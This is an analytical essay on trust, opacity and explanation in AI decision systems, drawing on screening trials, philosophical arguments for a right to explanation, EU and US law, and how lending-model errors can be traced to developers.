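Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a more consistent loss of trust in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In 13 experiments, people and organisations that disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than those that did not mention it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. A professor who uses AI to help grade therefore has a reason to stay silent if she thinks nobody will find out. These experiments measured trust in the people and organisations using AI,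 and people may react differently when judging the AI system itself.

More trust leads to more correct decisions when a system is accurate and more errors when it is poor, so none of these changes in trust is good or bad in itself. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) found both effects in one experiment. The 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. Those who said they trusted the system more were more likely to switch when they had been wrong and it was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong. Adding explanations did not affect their trust.

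People's answers to questionnaires about trust also don't reliably predict what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Reported reliance was higher among people who used the system's explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more. Looking at the evidence may have made people sceptical, or people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at it.

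People may behave differently when they trust a system because they can see its reasons than when they trust it because they have seen it succeed. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment with a simulated swarm of drones. People whose trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability relied on it more, whereas trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections. In the used-car experiment, however, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations changed how often people followed advice by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

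Sometimes transparency helps by giving people a reason to trust less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people advised by a poor AI system did worse than they would have done alone, partly because they expected AI to be good at the task. Their performance recovered once they learned how poor the system was, even though the researchers did not explain how it reasoned. A good system, also unexplained, helped people whether or not they knew its quality.

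### The case for accuracy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London draws on the history of medicine to argue that performance matters more than explanation. Doctors came to accept paracetamol, aspirin and lithium through clinical experience and trials, although nobody could explain how the drugs worked. London argues that the same standard should apply to AI.

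London's argument depends on how little doctors often know about causes. If they don't understand why a disease develops, they can't compare a model's reasons with the true causes, so they would be giving up accuracy for reasons they had no good way to judge. Suppose a readable model finds 850 of 1,000 cancers and an opaque one finds 900, with equally many false alarms. A hospital that chooses the readable model would miss 50 more cancers. London warns that preferring readable models to more accurate ones would leave patients with undiagnosed disease and unnecessary tests.

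Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base this view on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how they do it. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can similarly be justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose that a reliable AI system recommends. They call this computational reliabilism.

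Computational reliabilists ask for more than a high test score. Signs of reliability include how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and what experts know about the subject. Buijsman gives the example of a system said to detect criminality from photographs of faces. It would not count as reliable even if it did well on a test, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality. Someone therefore has to know what the system uses as evidence and how its developers built it. Computational reliabilism does not require explanations of individual outputs, but it could hardly work for a system whose owner kept everything secret.

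According to Buijsman, Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) responds to three main reasons for demanding explanations. People may want explanations to justify a decision, but a system's reliability can justify it. They may want to find discrimination, but comparing outcomes between groups can reveal it. They may also need to combine the system's output with their own judgement, but Krishnan thinks that for that they need only know which features the system used.

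Buijsman doubts the last claim because showing people how much each feature mattered has done little to improve their decisions. That evidence doesn't quite refute Krishnan. An officer who knows that the system is never given letters from employers can tell when she has information it lacks, and she doesn't need a score for each feature to act on that.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, distinguishes being justified in believing something from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a harsh treatment gives a patient the best chance of living another year. Her doctor may be justified in believing this, but it doesn't follow that the patient should have the treatment, since she may prefer a shorter time at home. The objection gives the doctor no reason to doubt the prediction, but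 it limits what the system's record can justify.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest example for those who argue that a good record is enough for trust is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

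| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers missed at screening and diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload. The trial mainly aimed to check that AI did not lead to many more missed cancers, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of at most 20%. The missed-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI therefore met the condition, but the apparent reduction could be due to chance.

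The benefit to patients is less certain than the detection figures suggest. The rates in the table imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more cancers found, but only about 0.2 fewer diagnosed later. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

Even so, the trial provides the kind of evidence that London asks for. It showed that a screening procedure using AI finds more cancers without more false alarms, and this conclusion holds whether or not anyone can explain why the system judged a particular mammogram as it did. But because the trial compared whole screening procedures, it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better still with more information about the system's outputs.

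### Accurate systems and wrong decisions

Buijsman argues that people who care only about outcomes should still worry about opacity. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system helps only if that person follows it at the right times.

Buijsman cites the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. On their own, people were right 55.5% of the time, and this fell to 53.9% after they saw the answers of a system that was 86% accurate. He attributes this to their reluctance to follow the more accurate system, since they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

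This overstates the case. The system was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of those they showed. On those reviews it did slightly worse than the participants. The 72% figure also covers only disagreements in which the participant was right. When the participant was wrong and the system was right, people kept their answer about 70% of the time.

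The switching rates still support a weaker version of his point. Suppose people had changed their answers at these rates with a system that was right 86% of the time, and that their errors were unrelated to its errors. Their final answers would have been right about 65% of the time, which is better than they did alone but far worse than the system.

In the same experiment, people who also saw which words had influenced the system improved from 53.9% to 56.3%, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over how they had done alone. When they had been wrong, they accepted 38.9% of its correct advice instead of 29.6%. Their resistance to wrong advice did not change significantly.

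Buijsman gives other evidence that AI help can make people perform worse. In one experiment, 758 management consultants worked either alone or with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Those who used it did 40% better than those who didn't at developing product ideas, but 23% worse at solving business problems for which the model lacked some of the relevant context. Consultants briefly trained to use it did even worse on those problems than untrained users. Current models are far more capable, but users still need to know which tasks a model handles badly.

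*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) makes a related argument in reply to critics who called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice" because it could lead to deaths. Hatherley and colleagues argue that the benefits of AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret and use its outputs, so a preference for accurate black boxes could be lethal too. If doctors ignored the opaque model that finds 900 cancers but followed the readable one that finds 850, the less accurate model would save more people.

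These arguments show that a system's accuracy is not enough to predict the quality of the decisions people make with it, but they don't show that explanations improve those decisions. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little, and he is more hopeful about explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check. Until such explanations exist for a given task, the safest response to his objection is to measure the quality of the decisions people make with the system's help.

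In the Swedish trial, radiologists and AI working together found 80.5% of cancers. That figure already reflects the effects of any good advice the radiologists ignored and any bad advice they followed. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, concern for outcomes is no reason to reject it.

### Roles for systems that nobody can explain

Buijsman wants hospitals and companies to be able to use opaque systems while still explaining their decisions. He proposes that they avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, such as "refuse this loan", and use AI for other tasks. A person would then make the decision and could give the reasons for it without mentioning the AI.

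In the first, doctors are trying to tell whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, who can explain it using the test results.

Another Swedish screening study replaced one of the two radiologists with an AI system. The remaining radiologist and the system judged each mammogram independently, and either could send a woman for further assessment. This increased the number of cancers found and saved radiologists' time. Because the radiologist didn't see the system's answer, it couldn't make her less careful in the way advice can.

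The third example is a health insurer that uses AI to approve straightforward claims. The system pays claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help. The insurer regularly checks a sample of automatic payments. Only an employee can reject a claim, so a person can give the customer reasons for every rejection.

This proposal deals well with the worst form of the problem, in which a person approves an output that she can't assess. However, an opaque system can still influence a decision that a person explains. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, the doctor may give a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Insurance employees know that the system did not approve the claims they receive, which might make them more suspicious. A customer whose claim waited three weeks for an employee might want to know why the system didn't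 pay it at once.

The use of AI in the large Swedish trial only partly fits Buijsman's proposal. The system decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram, and it also helped them look for cancer. If a single radiologist missed a woman's cancer, she could ask why she didn't get a second reader, and the answer would depend on the AI's score. The trial gives good grounds for the policy as a whole, even if nobody can explain that score.

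### When the record stops holding

A good record justifies trusting a system only while conditions stay similar to those in which it built that record. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that users often face cases unlike those used to estimate a system's accuracy. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Developers don't understand these systems well enough to predict such errors, so they generally discover them through extensive testing.

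The comparison with medicines is weaker here. An aspirin tablet has the same active ingredient as it did fifty years ago, and the human body has hardly changed. But a developer can update an AI system overnight and keep its name, so its old record belongs to a different model. Lending conditions can also change within months. Even the Swedish screening results might not hold in places with different equipment, patients or working practices. England is conducting its own, larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

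Seeing how a system reasons can sometimes reveal a problem before it shows up in the system's record. Caruana and colleagues could read their pneumonia model, so they could see that the pattern it had learned about asthma would become dangerous if a hospital used the model to decide which patients to send home. An ordinary accuracy test on past records would have missed this because the pattern held for past patients.

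After other changes, the system's reasons still look sensible. Suppose a town's largest factory announces it will close. The bank's system keeps approving loans to the factory's workers and gives their long employment as the reason. This explanation accurately reflects how the system decided, and long employment used to be a good sign that a borrower would repay. A loan officer will catch the error only if she has heard about the closure, and it will show up in the bank's records only after people miss payments.

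A bank can detect a rise in a system's error rate by continuing to check outcomes, but it needs enough cases. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the bank can expect about 20 errors in 200 checked decisions instead of 10. At the old rate, fewer than 0.5% of such samples would contain 20 or more errors, so the bank would have good reason to investigate. A decline that affects a small group is much harder to see. If seasonal workers make up 2% of applicants and the error rate for them rises from 5% to 50%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%. The bank has to check them separately, and it would need about 10,000 applications to get 200 from seasonal workers.

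A bank that judges an AI lending system by its record has to know which decisions were wrong, but refused applicants leave no repayments to check. The system can therefore wrongly refuse more and more seasonal workers, for example, while its record on approved loans stays excellent. To find these errors, the bank could have officers independently review a sample of refusals, or it could approve a small random sample of the applicants the system refused and see who repays.

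Explanations may help users stay alert in the meantime. In Spatola's 2024 experiment, as Buijsman describes it, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much when its accuracy fell. Explanations seemed to reduce this risk. But people can often check a puzzle's solution step by step, whereas the officer in the factory town needs news from outside the system.

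### Whether AI faces a stricter standard

Human experts are opaque too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have influenced them. A loan officer may similarly believe she refused an applicant because of an employment gap when the applicant's accent influenced her more.

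John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that some proposals hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We accept a judge's stated reasons without asking how the judge's brain works, and they think we should expect only the same kind of reasons for an AI system's decisions. London argues similarly from medicine, where doctors often recommend treatments without being able to explain why they work.

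Buijsman replies that imperfect human explanations are still useful because other people can evaluate them. If an officer says she refused an applicant because of an employment gap, a colleague can ask why she approved someone else with the same gap. She may have to change her decision even if the gap was never her real reason. He suggests that people started giving reasons, despite the effort it takes, because it improved their joint decisions. That is plausible, but he infers it from that effort and offers no direct test.

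A better argument for treating AI differently applies when one system makes decisions for a whole institution. Suppose a bank has 20 loan officers with equal caseloads, and one of them mistakes seasonal work for unemployment. About 5% of seasonal applicants will meet that officer, and those who apply again will probably meet someone else. If the bank's AI system makes the same mistake, it affects every seasonal applicant every time they apply. The bank therefore has more reason to look for errors in the system than in any one officer. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2022) also defends a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

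AI is also easier to test. A bank can run 10,000 old applications through its system, change one fact in each and compare the results. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would get tired and remember the earlier files. It is reasonable to ask for more testing of AI partly because the testing is easier. It is harder to justify rejecting a well-tested system for lacking an explanation that the officer couldn't give either.

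The need for transparency also depends on how much the system decides by itself. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the arguments in medicine and found a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Doctors already use some clinical tools that nobody can fully explain. The fairest comparison uses the same outcomes to judge decisions made with the system and decisions made without it. The Swedish researchers did this when they counted the cancers that radiologists missed in both groups.

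## What is owed to the person decided about

A bank can compare outcomes to show that its AI system makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did. An applicant it refuses may still not know whether to correct her file, pay off a debt or try another lender. The philosophers Kate Vredenburgh, Bram Vaassen and Seth Lazar each argue that accuracy isn't enough, because institutions also owe people an account of how they decide.

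### Speaking up for yourself

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model that scored schoolteachers, to help decide whom to fire. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissals. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to argue as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to put their interests to decision-makers, adapt to the rules and get mistakes corrected.
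2. Some institutions have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. These include the state and firms that control access to important goods, such as jobs. They are fair and legitimate only if the people under them can advocate for themselves.
3. People can't do so without an explanation of the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.

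She concludes that people have a right to an explanation.

Vredenburgh draws on the case of Kyle Behm to defend step 3. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. She thinks most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have filed one. They would first have needed to know why employers considered the test relevant to the job.

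Step 4 is the weakest. An accurate explanation may be too complicated to use, a simple one may be wrong, and tailoring one to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh would let institutions keep a complex model and describe its rules more simply. She also proposes free experts, such as a caseworker who can tell a benefit claimant which signature is missing. She points to an Australian benefits system that treated income as if it were earned evenly through the year, so many seasonal workers were wrongly accused of owing money. Once the general method became public, people could correct their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

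That system's one flaw was crude enough to describe in a sentence, but a machine-learning model may go wrong only for an unusual combination of facts, which a simple description would leave out. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will be hard to explain. If the stakes are high and a decision harms people or denies them an entitlement, she would rule out opaque systems that give them no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She reads American law as treating credit like an entitlement, so her argument may require lenders to use simpler models rather than write better summaries.

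Simpler models may be less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and other people can check it, and that insisting on such explanations makes decisions worse when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify explanations in particular settings. Their objection has less force for lending than for choosing a chief executive, because a lender at least knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay.

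### Planning a life

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a government that fills every post with the help of a system called GOV-1. No human panel or rival system picks better candidates. Applicants can ask for a separate review without AI, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to take an extra maths course or keep her role in the student union.

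Vaassen starts from the observation that people plan by finding out what important decisions depend on and preparing accordingly. He defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its outputs, so an opaque system always leaves her unaware of some ways to influence them. If the outputs decide something life-changing, she loses some of her ability to shape her life according to her goals. Autonomy matters morally, so transparency is worth demanding even from a system that is accurate, fair and open to appeal. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for missing a goal if they couldn't know how to reach it.

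Withholding information from people may not reduce their autonomy, because information gives them control only if they can act on it. Vaassen wants people to know the robust patterns, which hold for many applicants. He sees little value in learning, for instance, that a Twitter name without numerals raises one narrow group's chances by 0.02%. But a complex and accurate system may have few robust patterns.

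GOV-1 also controls every government job. Someone who can choose among ten lenders with different rules loses much less when one of them keeps its rules secret. Vredenburgh thinks personalised explanations matter less where lenders use different scoring models.

### Power that the public can check

Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies only those people and keeps no record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, and the passer-by has no way to tell whether the order carries any authority. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks the town has failed to give its constables any authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

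Lazar applies the same idea to organisations that use computer systems to govern, that is, to settle, apply and enforce an institution's rules. Power over other people threatens their freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to run their society together. When the stakes are high, it is therefore normally acceptable only if the right people exercise it through proper procedures. He argues that power can meet this standard only if the community can find out that it does, which requires those in power to be able to explain how they decide.

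The explanation he has in mind is mostly about procedure. Officials should be able to show which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised its use. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow the account, but she doesn't need the technical details of the model. Officials don't have to explain every decision in advance, as long as they can explain it on request.

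Lazar also answers London's argument that patients rightly prefer an effective treatment to one that doctors can explain. In medicine, trials can measure how well a treatment works, and doctors usually want what their patients want. Both conditions are often missing when organisations use AI to exercise power, for instance when a bank refuses loans.

Lazar's conclusion offers a refused applicant less than it seems to, because he thinks institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. On his view, if the refusal was justified in substance, the applicant will often have no valid complaint of her own, even if the procedure was illegitimate and the public does have one. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and presents the duty he describes as unrelated to whether individuals understand their own outcomes. But Lazar does count decision subjects among those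 who are owed an explanation.

Lazar argues that if an organisation uses AI to govern, it has these duties. When the argument is applied to credit, its weakest point is the assumption that the lender governs. A benefits office plainly governs, but a bank that turns down one customer among many seems closer to a shop that declines a sale. A credit bureau whose scores every lender uses falls somewhere in between.

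### Explaining the system instead of the decision

An organisation might meet much of this demand without explaining any single output. Buijsman describes two proposals of this kind, one by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) and one of his own (2024). The organisation would publish what the system is for, how its developers turned that goal into technical specifications, and how well it performs. It would also report the system's biases and how well human oversight and complaints procedures work. People could then judge whether the system serves their interests, and object if it doesn't, even when nobody can explain the model.

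But it does little for someone who thinks one decision is wrong. Suppose a bank publishes figures showing that its system misjudges seasonal workers far more often than salaried applicants. A campaign group could use those figures to demand that the bank stop using the system for seasonal workers. A campsite worker whom the bank refused would learn that the system often misjudges people like her, but not whether it misjudged her or what to put in an appeal. She might accept every fact in her file and object only to the bank's reasoning, for example that a break each winter makes her a bad risk. As Buijsman acknowledges, she can't argue against that reasoning until she knows what it was.

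Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right to an explanation. They argue that explanations are usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from them.

These cases are rarer where other safeguards correct more errors. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year. If showing applicants their data corrects 600 of those refusals and a fresh review by an employee corrects another 300, explanations can help at most the remaining 100 people. At a bank that offers neither safeguard, explanations could help all 1,000.

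### What one refused applicant can do

A simplified, invented example shows what different explanations are good for. A bank scores applicants with this formula and accepts anyone who gets at least 51 points:

**score = 2 × annual income (in €1,000s) + 4 × years in current job − 3 × card debt (in €1,000s)**

The campsite worker earns €26,000 and owes €3,000 on a credit card. She has worked at the same campsite for five years, but the bank's record shows zero years because of the winter breaks. Her score is 52 + 0 − 9 = 43, and the bank refuses the loan. With the correct record, she would have scored 63.

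| What the bank gives her | What she can do with it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons: "length of employment" and "card debt" | Question the employment record, and guess that repaying the debt would help | How much each factor counted and how close she was to the cutoff |
| A counterfactual: "with €4,000 more income you would have been accepted" | Aim for a definite income | That her record contains an error, and that repaying the card would also have been enough |
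| The full formula and the cutoff | Calculate her score as 63 and conclude that the bank has a fact wrong | Why the bank gives each factor the weight it does |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using these explanations for automated decisions, partly to show people how to get a better result. A bank can produce one by recalculating an applicant's score with changed inputs.

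The counterfactual in the table is true, since €4,000 more income would have brought her to exactly 51. But paying off the card would have brought her to 52, and she may find that much easier than getting a raise. Programs that generate counterfactuals often look for the smallest change, and Vaassen objects that what counts as small depends on a person's circumstances. He would offer people several realistic options. She needs none of them in this case, because the mistake was the bank's, but if she acts on the bank's statement, she might spend a year looking for better-paid work to make up for it.

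An applicant may also be unable to make the suggested change without affecting another factor. For example, someone who leaves a job after two years for one that pays €4,000 more gains eight points for income but loses eight for employment. Barocas and colleagues make this point about counterfactual explanations in general, and warn that the lender may have changed its model by the time the person applies again.

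The full formula is the most useful of the three here only because it is so short. She still can't learn from it why a year in a job should count as much as €2,000 of income. To dispute that, she would need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the reasons in favour of the rule.

### What the law gives her

Under American law, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. But the official commentary on the regulation allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her. The notice can therefore list "length of employment" without saying that the lender has mistakenly recorded zero years. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy, but that won't help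 her find an error in the lender's own file.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to see the personal data that the bank holds about her, including the zero. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", but only for certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Vaassen feared in 2022 that lenders could avoid this duty by involving a person at some minor point. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily.

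The same court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her the extent to which different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither is concise and intelligible.

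The judgment thus favours something close to a counterfactual explanation. Together with the right to see her data, this could let the campsite worker find the zero in the bank's record and learn how the correct figure would have affected her score.

Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. These rules protect applicants from a flat refusal, but applicants may still face a dispute, and someone refused a €10 phone contract may well give up at that point. Vaassen warned that people would in practice lose their right to an explanation if every explanation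 first required proof that it gave away no secrets.

An American court dealt with secrecy differently in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Teachers whose jobs depended on secret scores could not check them for errors. The judge allowed their constitutional claim to go forward, reasoning that the proper remedy was to overturn the school district's policy and leave the vendor's trade secrets intact. That reasoning rests on the constitutional duties of public bodies, so a private bank's customer cannot rely on it.

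Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, whose rules take effect in stages, gives people a further right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft that Vaassen criticised in 2022 required transparency towards those who use AI systems but hardly any towards the people affected.

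Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer's refusal of an applicant on the basis of a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't specify whether a short list of "main elements" is enough or whether the applicant can expect to be told what would have changed the result.

### Gaming

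If people know what a system rewards, they may acquire it without becoming better candidates. Vaassen gives the example of GOV-1 favouring members of debating clubs. Students who want government jobs would join the clubs without caring about debate, and membership would become a worse sign of skill. People with more money or time would also find it easier to acquire what the system rewards.

Lazar answers that institutions can explain a sensitive system to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as an army might explain its use of AI to elected overseers but not to its enemies. This suits his argument but doesn't help a refused applicant find an error in her file. Vredenburgh would instead tell people what tends to cause the result the institution wants. If a bank explains that people with less debt are more likely to repay, an applicant who pays off her credit card becomes a safer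 borrower, and the bank loses nothing by explaining.

The objection is therefore serious for indicators that people can easily fake, but much less serious for debts and verified employment dates. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and they still find credit scores worth using.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

A different worry is that explanations make people accept decisions they ought to challenge. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these results on seven-point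 scales:

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers think explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, a feeling that accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. They see explanations as a way to strengthen courts' perceived legitimacy. But an explanation can make people feel respected without helping them find a mistake. The participants were also imagining a ruling, and someone who stood to lose a home might be harder to placate. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale.

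A fall in appeals is good if people drop hopeless cases and bad if they drop strong ones, and the Dublin averages don't distinguish between the two. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and one person in five appeals whether or not the ruling was wrong. The court then receives 200 appeals, 20 of them against wrong rulings. An explanation that helps people recognise errors might lead to 40 appeals against wrong rulings and 90 against correct ones. An explanation that only soothes people might halve both kinds of appeal, to 10 against wrong rulings and 90 against correct ones. Total appeals fall in both cases, to 130 and 100, but the court can correct up to 40 errors in the first case and at most 10 in the second. A court or bank that introduces explanations should therefore count successful appeals as well as total appeals.

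*An Uninterpretable Right* calls the explanation rights in the GDPR and the AI Act "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) more constructively use the values of contestation to define what these rights require in court. By that standard, a letter fails if it leaves the campsite worker feeling well treated but unaware of the zero in her record.

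Even a letter that reveals the zero can't overturn the refusal without an appeals process, as Vredenburgh accepts. She adds that an appeals process achieves little if people don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

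## How errors are traced to the developer

When a bank finds the mistake in the campsite worker's employment record, it can correct her file and lend her the money. But if the scoring model produced the mistake, every bank that uses the model will keep refusing loans to other seasonal workers. To stop that, someone has to trace the error to the model's developer and make the developer fix it.

### What accountability adds to disclosure

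In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) proposed a definition of accountability for the institutions of the European Union: having to answer to a body that can question, judge and sanction. He treats possible consequences as essential, because without them people or organisations are only volunteering information. A different body from the one asking the questions may impose them. For example, an ombudsman often can't punish anyone, but can expose a failure to a parliament that can.

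By this definition, transparency can provide the information accountability needs, but it isn't enough by itself, since nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation discloses. A software company that posts a 300-page description of its scoring model online, for example, doesn't have to answer anyone who reads it. If a regulator can order the company to explain why the model refuses so many seasonal workers, and can stop it from selling the model, the company is accountable even if the public never sees its answer.

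A judgement against the company can lead to different remedies. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of research on accountability, reports four: correcting the error for the person affected, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and making sure the error doesn't happen again. Approving the campsite worker's loan corrects the error for her, but other seasonal workers need the same error to be prevented in future.

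### Six steps from an error to a remedy

Suppose the company has sold its model to 40 banks. Each step towards a remedy depends on information that someone else may hold:

| Step | Information needed | Who usually has it | How the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | The applicant's real work history and the one the model used | The applicant has the first, the bank the second | Nobody compares the two |
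| The bank preserves a record | The data sent to the model, its output, its version and what the officer did | The bank or the developer | The log omits the data, or the bank deletes it too soon |
| The bank reports the error | A description of the error and of any similar cases | The bank | The bank corrects one file and tells nobody |
| An investigator finds the cause | How the model converts work history into points | The developer | The bank can't inspect the model, and the developer can't see the file |
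| The investigator decides who was responsible | The developer's instructions and tests, and the bank's procedures | Both organisations | Each blames the other |
| Someone provides a remedy | The other applicants whom the error affected | All 40 banks | Nobody looks through past refusals |

If each of the six steps succeeds for 80% of the errors that reach it, about 26% of errors (0.8⁶) get through all six. If people notice only 20% of errors and the other steps still work 80% of the time, the figure falls to 6.6%. Perfect record-keeping would then raise it only to 8.2%, while doubling the share of errors that people notice would raise it to 13.1%. A record-keeping law therefore does more good if applicants can also see the data about them, which helps them notice errors.

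Tracing errors back can be useful even if it usually fails, because one well-documented case that reaches the developer may be enough to correct the model for everyone. If 40 banks each get two complaints a year from seasonal workers and don't pass them on, every bank may dismiss its two as isolated mistakes. A developer or regulator that received all 80 would be much more likely to see a pattern.

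### What a log can settle

A log is an automatic record of what a system did and when. In the campsite worker's case, an investigator could compare the work history that the bank sent to the model with the number of years the model counted:

| What the investigator finds | Where the error probably arose |
|---|---|
| The bank sent all five summers, and the model counted zero years | The developer's rule for gaps in employment |
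| The bank sent only the latest contract, although the instructions asked for the full history | The bank's procedures |
| The bank sent only the latest contract, and the instructions didn't mention seasonal work | Both organisations |
| The model counted five years and recommended the loan, but the officer refused it | The officer's judgement |

An investigator could not tell the first three apart using a log that kept only the final score.

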